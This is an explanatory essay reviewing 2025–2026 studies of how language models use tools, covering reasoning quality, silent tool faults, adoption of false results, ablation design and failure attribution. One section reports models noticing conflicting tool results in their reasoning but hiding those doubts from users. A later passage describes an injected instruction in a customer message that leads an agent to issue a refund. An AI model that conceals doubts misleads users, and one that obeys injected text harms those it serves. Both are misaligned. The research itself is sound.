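A model can also use a correct result faithfully and still rely on it too much. One competition problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash first used algebra to find that 6 to 11 works, since 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. Then it wrote a Python script to try every pairing for many starting numbers. The script also found 1 to 6 and 2 to 7, and the model concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

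They are the only solutions, but a script can't try every starting number. What the answer lacks is a short argument. If the smallest number is *n*, the smallest possible sum of two products is *n*(*n* + 3) + (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2), and the largest possible third product is (*n* + 4)(*n* + 5). The first exceeds the second by

*n*² − 3*n* − 18 = (*n* − 6)(*n* + 3),

which is positive whenever *n* is greater than 6. Only six starting numbers remain, and a script can check those completely. The code was useful, then, but the model never worked out why it could stop searching.

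The example comes from *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025), published at ACL in July 2026. The paper calls this failure Tool-Induced Myopia, in which access to a tool narrows a model's reasoning to what the tool can compute. Using code for an exact calculation within a full derivation doesn't count as Tool-Induced Myopia.

To measure it, they collected 1,679 competition problems for which Python helps but isn't enough, and named the set PyMath. GPT-5 selected the problems. When two of the researchers checked a sample, they both agreed with 76% of its selections, so code alone may be enough for some of the rest. They then gave seven models 1,000 of the problems, with and without a Python interpreter, and used four measures:

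- Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems with the right answer.
- Win rate is how often a judge, again GPT-5, prefers one version's solution to the other's because its reasoning has fewer errors.
- Miss rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks.
- The step score comes from a process reward model, a network trained to rate each step of a solution as sound or not.

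The last three cover only problems that the model answered correctly, because they concern how it reached the answer. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is without code and the second is with code.

| | Accuracy | Miss rate | Step score | Judge preferred the version with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 93.0 → 88.9 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 88.6 → 85.9 | 45.6 |
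| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 73.6 → 67.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 57.5 → 50.2 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 65.0 → 68.5 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 81.5 → 78.8 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 77.9 → 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 76.7 → 71.1 | 47.6 |

On average, code raised accuracy but worsened all three measures of reasoning: the miss rate rose, the step score fell, and the judge preferred the version with code less than half the time. The paper's summary states that models without tools win "up to 41.5% more often". This figure is the ratio of two win rates for GPT-4.1 mini, whose solutions won 58.6% of comparisons without code and 41.4% with it (58.6 ÷ 41.4 = 1.415), a gap of 17.2 percentage points. The average split was 52.4% to 47.6%.

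The summary also puts that figure, which came from GPT-4.1 mini, next to a gain in accuracy of up to 19.3 points, which came from o4-mini. Code made GPT-4.1 mini slightly less accurate. The judge narrowly preferred o4-mini's solutions with code and clearly preferred Claude Opus 4's. Because o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 account for more than 80% of the total gain in accuracy, the judge didn't find the reasoning worse where code helped most.

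The other measures have problems too. The process reward model gave GPT-4.1 mini its highest score and GPT-5 its lowest, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues point out that such models rate long chains of reasoning poorly. Claude Opus 4's step score fell by 20 points, but the judge preferred its solutions with code. Without that model, the average fall shrinks from 5.6 points to 3.2. Miss rate is the most consistent measure, since it rose for all seven models, but it penalises valid solutions that take a different route from the reference.

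GPT-5 was also both a judge and a subject. A bias towards its own solutions wouldn't affect comparisons between two versions of the same model, but a general preference for written derivations over code would. The evidence supports a small shift away from written argument in most of the models. There is weaker evidence that their solutions became worse.

### More calls, a manual audit and a remedy

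The gap widened as a model made more calls. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues grouped solutions by number of calls, from 0–3 up to 12 or more. In the groups with more calls, the judge favoured the version without code more often, and the solutions with code usually missed more of the reference steps. Hard problems probably prompt more calls, which could explain some of this. The miss rate did not correlate significantly with the length or complexity of the code. Solutions with code had fewer slips in algebra and arithmetic, but more unjustified leaps, unproven assumptions and unsuitable strategies.

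The researchers read the most suspicious solutions themselves. For each model, they chose the ten with the highest miss rate among solutions that had a right answer, had lost to the version without code, and had a step flagged as unsound. They found Tool-Induced Myopia in 38 of these 70 solutions (54.3%). This confirms that the failure exists, but it can't show how common it is, because the sample contains only the worst cases. Even when all the measures agreed, they were wrong nearly half the time. Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini had more confirmed cases than the Gemini models, although the judge had preferred their solutions with code.

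One remedy was to add a sentence to the prompt asking GPT-4.1 to treat code and its results only as hints. The judge preferred the resulting solutions to the model's usual solutions with code 52.7% of the time, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. The other was to train GPT-4.1 on pairs of solutions with the same intermediate and final results, teaching it to favour the solution that derived those results over the one that relied on code. The trained model won 58.2% of comparisons with the untrained one, and its miss rate fell from 49.9% to 46.6%. Its accuracy rose by 0.6 points, or six problems in 1,000, which could easily be chance, and its step score fell from 85.9 to 83.3. Because the solutions in each pair had the same results, the training taught the model more about presenting and justifying solutions than about finding them.

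### Tools that fail silently

The tools in both of these studies worked correctly. Real tools also fail, sometimes with an error message and sometimes by returning a wrong value that looks normal. *Tools Fail* (2024) called the second kind "silent" errors and tested whether models detected them when using a broken calculator. Several studies from 2026 measure the problem in longer tasks and with newer models.

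In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) put one fault into each of a series of multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. In some runs, the tool timed out, was missing or had a renamed input, and the model received an error message. In others, the call succeeded, but the result had a number changed by 20% to 60%, an item missing from a list or a field replaced. Six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with an altered result.

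Even the second figure, 58.8%, overstates how often the models noticed a wrong value, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked. If they would have reported a problem in that same share of runs whatever the tool returned, the wrong value itself prompted a report in only about 44% of the remaining runs ((58.8 − 26.8) ÷ (100 − 26.8)). The equivalent figure for error messages is 88%.

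Checking the final outcome also fails to reveal a silent fault. Because the models vary from run to run, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3% of the time. Runs with a silent fault matched a fault-free run almost as often, 60.4% of the time. When the model only reads a wrong value and passes it on, files and bookings are as they should be, but the user receives a false figure.

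*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares the harm done by a faulty tool with that of having no tool, by running the same tool-calling loop with correct results, no useful results and misleading results. The first column gives the score for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on grade-school maths with a calculator. The other columns show how closely the words of an answer match the correct one on HotpotQA.

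| | Qwen2.5-7B, calculator | Qwen2.5-7B, search | GPT-4o, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 83.0 | 44.8 | 65.8 |
| No useful results | 52.0 | 22.3 | 52.7 |
| Misleading results | 14.0 | 4.7 | 2.8 |

The faulty calculator was off by about 10% and gave the same wrong answer every time the model repeated a calculation. If it were completely reliable on a share *q* of the questions and faulty on the rest, the model's expected score would be

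83*q* + 14(1 − *q*),

which exceeds the 52 it gets with no calculator results only when *q* is above 0.55. A calculator that worked on half the questions would be worse than none. (The calculator test had only 100 questions, so the threshold is approximate.)

The misleading search pages were about other subjects, and GPT-4o used 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps on average, which suggests that it kept looking for something useful until it ran out of steps. Its very low score therefore doesn't reflect only misplaced trust. When only the first search went wrong, Qwen2.5-7B recovered most of its score, reaching 39.1.

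### Replacing a right answer with a wrong one

The clearest sign that a model trusts a tool too much is that it gives up an answer it can get right alone. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools: web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a code executor for arithmetic. They replaced the relevant part of each result with something plausible but wrong. For example, search results might name a former German chancellor as the current one. The adoption rate is how often the false content reached the final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model had answered correctly without tools in at least two of three attempts.

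| | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The averages combine very different results. With the code executor, the override rate was 60.2% for GPT-5.4 nano but 7.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In a smaller test with 90 search questions, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) still adopted the false answer about half the time, with override rates between 33% and 40%.

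Adopting a false search result is often reasonable, since the world may have changed after the model's training. Adopting a false arithmetic result is harder to justify, because the product of 867 and 671 never changes. When six of the models received the same false outputs as information from the user instead of the executor, their adoption rate fell from 40.2% to 1.8%, so they evidently could do the arithmetic and reject a wrong answer. However, the source was not the only difference between the two set-ups, because the prompt in the executor version also instructed the model to use the tool.

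Faults that arise naturally may do less damage than planted ones. *ToolGate* (2026) examined a model that uses visual tools to answer questions about images. When a tool's output was wrong and the model's provisional answer was right, the model switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). This rate is rough because another model judged which outputs were wrong, and two rounds of judging disagreed on 35% of the cases.

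Studies also disagree on whether stronger models are better at resisting false tool results. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted less false content, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports the opposite for models that could consult a graph neural network, a classifier for linked data such as citation networks. The models copied its output wholesale, and the stronger ones copied it more completely, even where they could have done better without it. The findings may differ because some results are easier for a model to check than others. A model can redo a multiplication but can't retrace how a trained classifier reached its label.

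### Doubts that don't reach the user

A model can notice a problem with a false result and adopt it anyway. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning that two Qwen3 models wrote before answering. In runs where the models adopted a false output from the code executor, the reasoning mentioned some conflict 88% to 96% of the time and contained the correct value 64% to 73% of the time. Almost none of the final answers mentioned the doubt. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of answers containing false content from search or the code executor warned the user, or 1.5% when one unusually cautious model was excluded.

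In Kraishan's results, versions of a model that reason at length before answering reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. A model that had noticed nothing would have little reason to change its next action, so the reasoning models may have noticed faults and acted on them without saying so. Kraishan counted only problems that the model mentioned after seeing the result. In Yang and colleagues' tests, both Qwen3 models adopted fewer false results when they reasoned first. However, the extra changes of action in Kraishan's results didn't lead to more recoveries.

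The reverse also happens. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B used more words of doubt early in the runs it went on to fail, but still followed the misleading evidence.

### When to believe a surprising result

In both ToolFailBench and the faulty-tool experiments, a tool returns a value that conflicts with the model's own answer. Soni marks the model down for keeping its answer, whereas Yang and colleagues mark it down for giving that answer up.

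When a tool's result and the model's own answer disagree, the source that is more reliable for that question is more likely to be right. If the tool is right with probability *t*, the model's own answer is right with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, then the chance that only the tool is right is *t*(1 − *m*), and the chance that only the model is right is *m*(1 − *t*). The first is larger exactly when *t* is larger than *m*. For today's share price, *t* might be 0.99 and *m* 0.05, so the model should accept even a very surprising figure. For a simple sum, *m* might be 0.999. If the tool is still right 99% of the time, then in a disagreement it is about ten times as likely as the model to be wrong.

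A model that understood its task would therefore treat the two cases differently, but ToolFailBench instructs the model in its finance prompt that "the tool return is ground truth" and that it should report the return even when it contradicts common knowledge. A model that keeps a remembered value therefore disobeys the prompt as well as making a mistake, and a high score shows that a model follows the instruction but doesn't show that it has weighed the evidence.

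The same prompt also allows the sensible compromise of reporting the tool's value and adding that it looks wrong. Yang and colleagues would still count that answer as adopting false content, since they record warnings separately. If only adoption without a warning counted as failure, the two tests would be more alike, but the results would hardly change because warnings were so rare.

Prompting models to doubt tool results can make them less accurate when those results are correct. When Yang and colleagues told six models to compare search results with what they already knew, the adoption rate fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results also fell, from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to make further tool calls to investigate conflicts left accuracy unchanged but reduced adoption only to 70.0%. In Kraishan's longer tasks, an instruction to check each result did not change how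 often two Claude models detected a silent fault.

Rejecting a bad result also helps only if the model has a better answer to fall back on. Zhang and colleagues tried repeating each query and discarding results that didn't agree. With Qwen2.5-7B, this caught nearly all the misleading results but improved the score only a little, because the model often didn't know the answer itself. With Llama 3.1 8B, it made performance worse.

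Repeating a query also can't expose a tool that is wrong in the same way every time, as the code executor was in Yang and colleagues' experiment. For each problem, the executor multiplied every number the program printed by the same factor. A model that reran the calculation would have gotten the same wrong answer, but one that had the executor print the number 1 would have seen the error at once.

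## Replacing one part at a time to find where a run fails

When a model with tools gives a wrong answer, the cause might be its plan, one of its calls, a faulty result or the way it used a good result. An experimenter can narrow this down by changing only one part of the system and measuring how the score changes. This works only if the change doesn't affect the other parts. Ghoshal and Al-Bustami (2026), in *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?*, raised GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about events from 47.5% to 67.5%. But they added a planning stage and tools at the same time, so we can't tell from the comparison which of the two helped.

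### From plain reasoning to a working calculator

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) added the parts one by one. (This is a different group from the one that tested models with misleading search results.) They took 500 problems from GSM8K and wrote four longer versions of each, adding sentences that sound relevant but don't help. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. An added sentence might mention that Marcus sold clips to other customers last summer.

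Three models from 2025 answered every version in four set-ups:

- plain chain of thought, without tools
- the prompt format used for function calling (another name for tool calling), still without tools
- the same format with a no-op tool, a calculator that accepts calls but returns nothing useful
- the same format with a real calculator

Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, scored 85.44%, 84.84%, 30.64% and 52.08%. The three changes add up to the whole difference between plain reasoning and the working calculator:

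−0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the test on HotpotQA's Wikipedia questions, with tools for searching and reading the text. The table gives each change in percentage points.

| | Adding the format | Adding a no-op tool | Making the tool work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems, Qwen3-4B | −0.60 | −54.20 | +21.44 | −33.36 |
| Word problems, Qwen3-32B | −12.84 | −27.64 | +24.84 | −15.64 |
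| Word problems, GPT-4.1-mini | −3.96 | −37.92 | +27.76 | −14.12 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | −3.87 | −14.23 | +15.63 | −2.47 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | −0.17 | −1.91 | +0.96 | −1.12 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | −1.40 | −0.78 | +1.57 | −0.62 |

They call the loss from the calling procedure a "tool-use tax", and conclude that on the word problems it outweighs what the calculator adds.

Distracting text isn't the main cause of this weakness, though the researchers present it as one that appears when the text is distracting. The scores above include the original problems, and on those alone Qwen3-4B's score fell further, from 91.0% to 51.2%. The other two models also lost more on the original problems than on average. When the researchers removed the distracting sentences and kept the calculator, Qwen3-4B's overall score rose only from 52.1% to 52.5%.

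### What a no-op tool takes away

When the no-op tool is added, the model starts making calls but doesn't receive the numbers those calls should return. The prompt requires the calculator for all arithmetic and forbids the model from computing anything itself, so a model that follows the prompt has no way to get the answer. Some of the 54-point loss must therefore come from the missing numbers rather than from making calls.

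The combined effect of the last two changes is more reliable than the effect of either one alone. Together they lower Qwen3-4B's score from 84.84% to 52.08%, a loss of 32.76 points that doesn't depend on the no-op tool. How that loss divides between the two changes does depend on what the no-op tool returns. Suppose it had returned a message that the calculator was out of order and that the model should do the sum itself, and the model had then scored 80%. Making calls would seem to lower the score by about 5 points, and making the calculator work by another 28. The calculator would then look harmful instead of helpful, although nothing about the real system had changed.

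The HotpotQA results fit this explanation. The prompt already contains the text that answers each question, so a model loses little information when the search tool returns nothing, and the two larger models lost less than 2 points at that step. Zhang and colleagues offer a different reason, which may also be right: a model can often answer a factual question from partial evidence, but one lost step ruins a chain of arithmetic.

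They also argue that the calculator's help was mostly redundant. Qwen3-4B got 673 cases right with the real calculator and wrong with the no-op one, and it had solved 603 of these (89.6%) by plain reasoning. But it solved 85.4% of all cases by plain reasoning, so almost any selection of cases would have given a similar figure.

Because a calculator does the sums, the errors behind the 32.76 points must lie in what the model asked it to calculate or in what the model did next. In 58% of its failed runs, Qwen3-4B made too few successful calls to complete the calculation. Zhang and colleagues tested this diagnosis by training a small classifier that can make the model continue with another call when it is about to answer. On new problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1%. Asking the model to reason in words between calls as well raised the score to 74.9%, compared with about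 83% for plain chain of thought.

Much of the "tax" on this model was therefore a failure of meta-level reasoning, because the model stopped before finishing the problem. It rarely failed on the same problems without tools, so the tool set-up must have caused the failure. The extra call recovered less than a quarter of the gap for Qwen3-32B, because that model lost more from the prompt format, which an extra call can't fix.

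### An oracle that returns the answer

Another set-up replaces the calculator with an oracle that returns the correct final answer whatever the model asks. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 52.1% with the real calculator to 89.2% with the oracle. Zhang and colleagues treat the difference as an upper limit on the losses from computation and conclude that computation is the main bottleneck.

But the real calculator already computes correctly. If the model sends it 48 ÷ 2, it returns 24, and the model still has to add 48. The oracle returns 72, which makes the addition unnecessary. Because the oracle supplies part of the plan as well as the result, the 37-point gain doesn't measure object-level computation alone. To test planning separately, an experimenter could give the model the right expressions and let it send them to an ordinary calculator.

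An oracle like this can also mislead a model that works step by step. If the model asks for May's sales, it might take 72 as that month's figure and add 48 to get 120. This may be why GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2% with the answer available, below the 90.7% it reached with no tools. On the versions with paraphrased sentences, where it made an average of 2.15 calls per problem, it scored 76.4% with the oracle and 77.2% with the real calculator.

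### Damaging one stage of a tool call

In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) started with simple tool calls that almost always succeed, then damaged one stage. They tested seven models on 16 simulated tools, with tasks that need only one call. The scores are averages over mild, medium and heavy damage.

| What they damaged | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 97.9% |
| The tool's name or description | An internal code replaces a readable name | 91.8% |
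| The user's request | It contains distracting or conflicting details | 77.3% |
| The running of the tool | The service times out or completes only part of the job | 68.8% |
| The returned result | Values are missing, corrupted or in competition with others | 45.5% |

The models were thus much better at choosing a tool than at interpreting a damaged result. However, the lowest score, 14.2%, came from cases where part of the returned evidence was missing. A person checked 60 of these cases and found that the right answer could be fully or partly recovered from the result in 68% of them, but in only 35% of the heavily damaged ones. Some of the loss is therefore due to missing information, as with the no-op tool.

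Software works backwards from the visible error to find the earliest stage that failed. If a model picks the wrong tool and then fills in arguments suited to that tool, the visible error is a wrong argument, but the software records the choice of tool as the source. The visible error and its recorded source differed in 35.2% of failures with damaged names or descriptions, 63.8% of failures with a damaged run, and 0.3% of failures with damaged results.

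Zheng and colleagues then checked whether correcting the blamed stage would have rescued the task. It would have in 71 of 98 failures:

| Type of failure | Rescued |
|---|---|
| One error only | 48 of 48 |
| One error that led to others | 23 of 28 |
| Several independent errors | 0 of 22 |

The first row is true almost by definition, since a task that fails on only one point must pass once that point is corrected. The other rows are more informative because they show that tracing an error to its source usually works when one mistake causes the rest, but no single repair is enough when several mistakes are independent.

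Two small trials with GPT-5.4 mini are better evidence because the researchers ran the model again. When the user's request was unclear, many of the model's apparent argument errors came from choosing the wrong tool. The model succeeded on 21 of 30 tasks whether or not it was told to reason carefully about the arguments. When the tool names were unclear, adding readable names beside them raised success from 21 to 30 out of 30. Some improvement was likely because the readable names partly undo the damage, but together the trials suggest that a repair has to address the stage where the error began.

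The researchers also damaged two stages at once. At medium strength, success averaged 44.8%, compared with 62.1% for the more harmful of the two alone. A drop below the lower single score is to be expected, though, because independent faults multiply. The less harmful fault alone gave about 88.7%, so two independent faults would give roughly 0.621 × 0.887 = 55%. The further drop to 44.8% suggests that the faults made each other worse. With heavy damage, the same calculation predicts 21% and the measured success was 20%, so there is no sign of an interaction. (These are products of averages, so they are approximate.)

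### Decoy tools

A record of which tool a model chose doesn't show why it chose it. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, try to find out by adding decoys, each of which differs from a real tool in one respect. There are six kinds:

- a tool that returns old, stored data under a similar name
- a tool that needs an access key the model doesn't have
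- a tool whose description exaggerates its powers
- a tool that needs authorisation but doesn't mention it
- a tool with an outdated version or date
- a tool that covers only one special case, such as the weather in one city

When GPT-4.1 was asked to convert 5 miles to kilometres, it called "advanced_convert_units", a tool described as having "research-grade" accuracy, instead of the ordinary converter. A normal benchmark would record only that the model chose the wrong tool.

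Eight models attempted 120 tasks with 12 real tools and the decoys that suited each task. On average, decoys made up 1.0% of a task's calls for Claude Opus 4.8, 17.8% for GPT-5.2, 31.1% for GPT-4.1 and 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The larger models mostly chose decoys with exaggerated claims, while the two small models chose nearly every kind.

Choosing a decoy can be reasonable. A tool's description is often the only evidence a model has about it, so a claim of greater accuracy is some reason to prefer that tool. For the decoy with the hidden authorisation, the model has to infer the difference from hints such as the word "private" in its name. The design shows which difference the model failed to act on, but not whether the model overlooked it or judged it unimportant.

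Changing only the wording of tool descriptions tests whether boastful language explains a model's choice of tool. When Anand and Chattaraj made the descriptions less boastful, GPT-4.1 chose an exaggerated tool in 49.2% of the tasks that had one, down from 57.9%. The boasting therefore had some effect but can't explain most of these choices.

They also ran the tasks without decoys, which shows how much harm the decoys did. Adding decoys lowered GPT-5.2's success rate by 11 points but made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. This comparison is stronger evidence about harm than their finding that runs with more decoy calls failed more often. That pattern would appear even if decoys did no harm, because weak models are likely to choose more decoys and also to fail for other reasons.

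### Changing the conditions for a plan

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests planning without running the tools. Twelve models either write a whole plan or choose the next few steps of a partly finished task, and a language model judges whether the plan would work. The benchmark has 4,209 cases, some of which alter the available tools or make the task impossible.

Adding two to ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones lowered the share of whole plans that GPT-5 got right from 77.3% to 55.4%. When it had to choose only the next steps, the share fell from 85.3% to 78.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, falling 12.3 points on whole plans and 0.9 points on next steps. A whole plan requires more choices, so there are more chances to pick an irrelevant tool, and the model gets no feedback between choices. Some of the weakest models' scores hardly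 changed, but those models had written few correct plans to begin with.

In other cases, a tool returns an error but a suitable substitute is available. Gemini 3 Pro switched to the substitute 78.0% of the time and GPT-4o 42.3%. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried the broken tool again in 24.3% of cases.

On the impossible tasks, whether a model recognised a failure depended on what caused it. The table gives the share of these tasks that each model correctly refused.

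| | Conflicting instructions | Missing information | Missing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the better planners when a task was possible, but it rarely noticed that a necessary tool was missing.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a better plan leads to a better run. Three models wrote plans for tasks in two simulated environments and revised them after criticism from Gemini 3 Pro. The same executor then ran the original and revised versions, so only the plan changed. In ToolSandbox, one of the environments, the share of GPT-4o's plans that the judge considered correct rose from 61.5% to 84.5%. Its execution score, which measures how closely a run matches a reference, rose only from 79.2 to 83.3. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the results show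 that a judge can rate plans as much better when their execution improves far less. Because the criticism came from a stronger model, the results don't show how well GPT-4o could correct its own plans.

### Removing a plan or replacing it

An obvious way to test whether a plan matters is to remove it. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, show how this can mislead. They used tasks in which an agent can look up two useful pieces of information in either order, such as two of a customer's orders, and supplied a plan that put one of them first. On 96 retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna chose item A as follows:

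| Plan | Chose A |
|---|---|
| Look up A first | 90.9% |
| No plan | 84.9% |
| Look up B first | 0.3% |

Removing the first plan changes the choice by only 6 points, which makes the plan look unimportant. Replacing it with the opposite plan changes the choice by 91 points. Both results are correct, because Luna usually chose A anyway. The larger effect is the sum of two parts:

90.6 = 6.0 + 84.6.

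The 6.0 is the difference between the A-first plan and no plan, and the 84.6 is the difference between no plan and the B-first plan.

The model's behavior without a plan can also depend on trivial details. On a separate set of 20 retail tasks, A was the first order in the customer's account and B the last. Without a plan, Luna chose A 96.7% of the time, but never did so when Li and colleagues reversed the list. The measured effect of removing the A-first plan therefore rose from 3.3 to 100 points. Switching between the two plans had an effect of 100 points with either list order.

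The same problem affects the no-op calculator. Removing a part measures its value compared with whatever the model does instead, so the result also depends on that fallback.

A plan can control a model's choices without helping it succeed. When Li and colleagues let Luna finish 15 retail tasks, it succeeded in 80.0% of runs without a plan, 77.8% with the A-first plan and 75.6% with the B-first plan. These differences are small enough to be chance. In another test, a single sentence stating the priority changed choices by 87 to 100 points on retail and airline tasks. The large effects show that the models followed an instruction about what to do first, but aren't evidence that they needed or used a longer plan.

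### Plans that agents declare

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, which found that agents often depart from their own plans, compares three set-ups. In the first, the agent acts without a plan. In the second, its declared plan is in the prompt. In the third, separate software enforces the type of plan it has chosen. With the plan only in the prompt, Gemma-4-26B, one of the three models tested, followed the plan's structure in 12.1% of runs on coding tasks, below the 22% to 45% range in the researchers' summary.

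These percentages are uncertain because it is hard to tell whether an action carries out a step. A program checked whether the agent completed the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. It agreed only weakly with two human readers (0.31 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the readers agreed with each other only slightly more (0.35).

The rise in success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld's household tasks also overstates the benefit of following a plan. The 92% comes from a "search" method that gives DeepSeek-V4-Flash extra attempts, since the model writes several plans, runs each one and keeps the most promising run. Success was 56% when software made the model follow one fixed plan, 63% when software let it revise the plan after each step, and 84% with a method that divided the task into subgoals. Enforcing a plan's structure seems to help, but how much depends heavily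 on the type of plan.

The researchers tested the role of extra attempts more directly and found that most of the apparent benefit of matching the plan to the task came from trying more than once. They ran four types of planning on every task and counted a task as solved if any of them worked. This beat the best single type, but on three of the four benchmarks, running the best single type three times did about as well, with differences between −2.5 and +2.7 points.

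Judging the plans in advance wouldn't have helped much. Across individual ALFWorld tasks, the correlation between a plan's rating and its success was never above 0.18.

### Reading the record or running it again

In most studies of failed agents, a person or a language model reads the record of a finished run and labels the step that went wrong, without replacing any part of the run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives an example of how this can pick out the wrong step. A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The call looks like the mistake because it sends the money, but it only carries out the agent's earlier decision.

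*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tries to separate the step that introduced an error from later steps that passed it on. For each suspicious step, a language model judges whether repairing it would have prevented the failure. This is the right question, but the model only predicts the answer. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) instead define a test that replaces the step, reruns the later steps and checks whether the run then succeeds.

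Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that only this kind of test supports a causal claim. Labels can't show whether something caused a failure or merely happened in the same run. For example, agents might repeat themselves in most failed runs because they are already stuck, in which case stopping the repetition wouldn't prevent the failure.

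Agreement with human labels can also be a poor test of a diagnosis. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite a finding that always blaming the last step matches the labels 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. Their own test has no labels. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. Software restores the exact situation before that step and makes the replacement, and the original agent continues from there five times. The score is

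success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action replayed.

The second term is a placebo, which subtracts the benefit of just trying again. If the agent succeeds in three of five runs with the new action and one of five with the original, the repair scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, or 40 points. On 62 failures in a simulated back office, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points. Making a strong model intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so blaming the end of a run works much less well here than with labels.

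A successful repair doesn't identify the original cause. Suppose an agent reads an outdated refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the current policy at step 39 could rescue the run, even though nothing went wrong at step 39. A failed repair can also mislead. If the agent has misread the customer's name as well, correcting either mistake alone won't be enough. Canale and Soulis therefore claim to measure whether an intervention works, not whether it found the earliest cause. A careful reading of the record may better show how the old policy led to the wrong refund, and rerunning the agent from step 5 can then test that explanation.

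Early mistakes are also harder to study when they change the outside world. If the agent has issued the wrong refund, an experimenter might delete the mistake from the text the agent reads but leave the refund in the database. The agent then continues in a situation that could never have arisen, because the database still contains a refund that is missing from its history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that this measures only the effect of what the agent reads. To measure the mistake's full effect, the experimenter has to restart from before it happened or repair the database as well.

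A run restored from a saved state may not behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, then restored each one several times. Copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail, and saving that position removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a fixed script instead of a language model, and the final outcomes stayed the same, so the effect on real agents is unknown.

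## What the split can show about understanding

Suppose two people work on the bakery problem with a calculator. The first enters 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 and gets 74. The second subtracts the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them and gets 62. Most teachers would say that the first person understood the problem and the second didn't, even if neither could have done the arithmetic without the calculator.

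The same reasoning supports crediting a language model with understanding when it chooses the right operations. A calculator holds no information about loaves, so the person or model using it must supply the link between "returned" and addition. On this view, the Edinburgh models showed some understanding of the questions because they mostly called the tools each question required, and arithmetic errors don't count against that understanding.

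A person who enters the right expression for problem after problem almost always understands what the problems are about. We can infer this fairly safely because we know how people go wrong. A model might enter the right expressions for another reason, such as having read thousands of similar problems. It might also enter a wrong one for a reason that has little to do with understanding.

### Competence and performance

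Psychologists face a similar difficulty with infants and animals. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) separates competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. Babies stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface, so they evidently expect things to fall. They also drop their toys without concern, which might suggest that they lack this expectation, but they may do so simply because they can't control their hands well.

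The distinction can also help show that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing doesn't require a vocal tract, his failure makes it more likely that the ability was absent.

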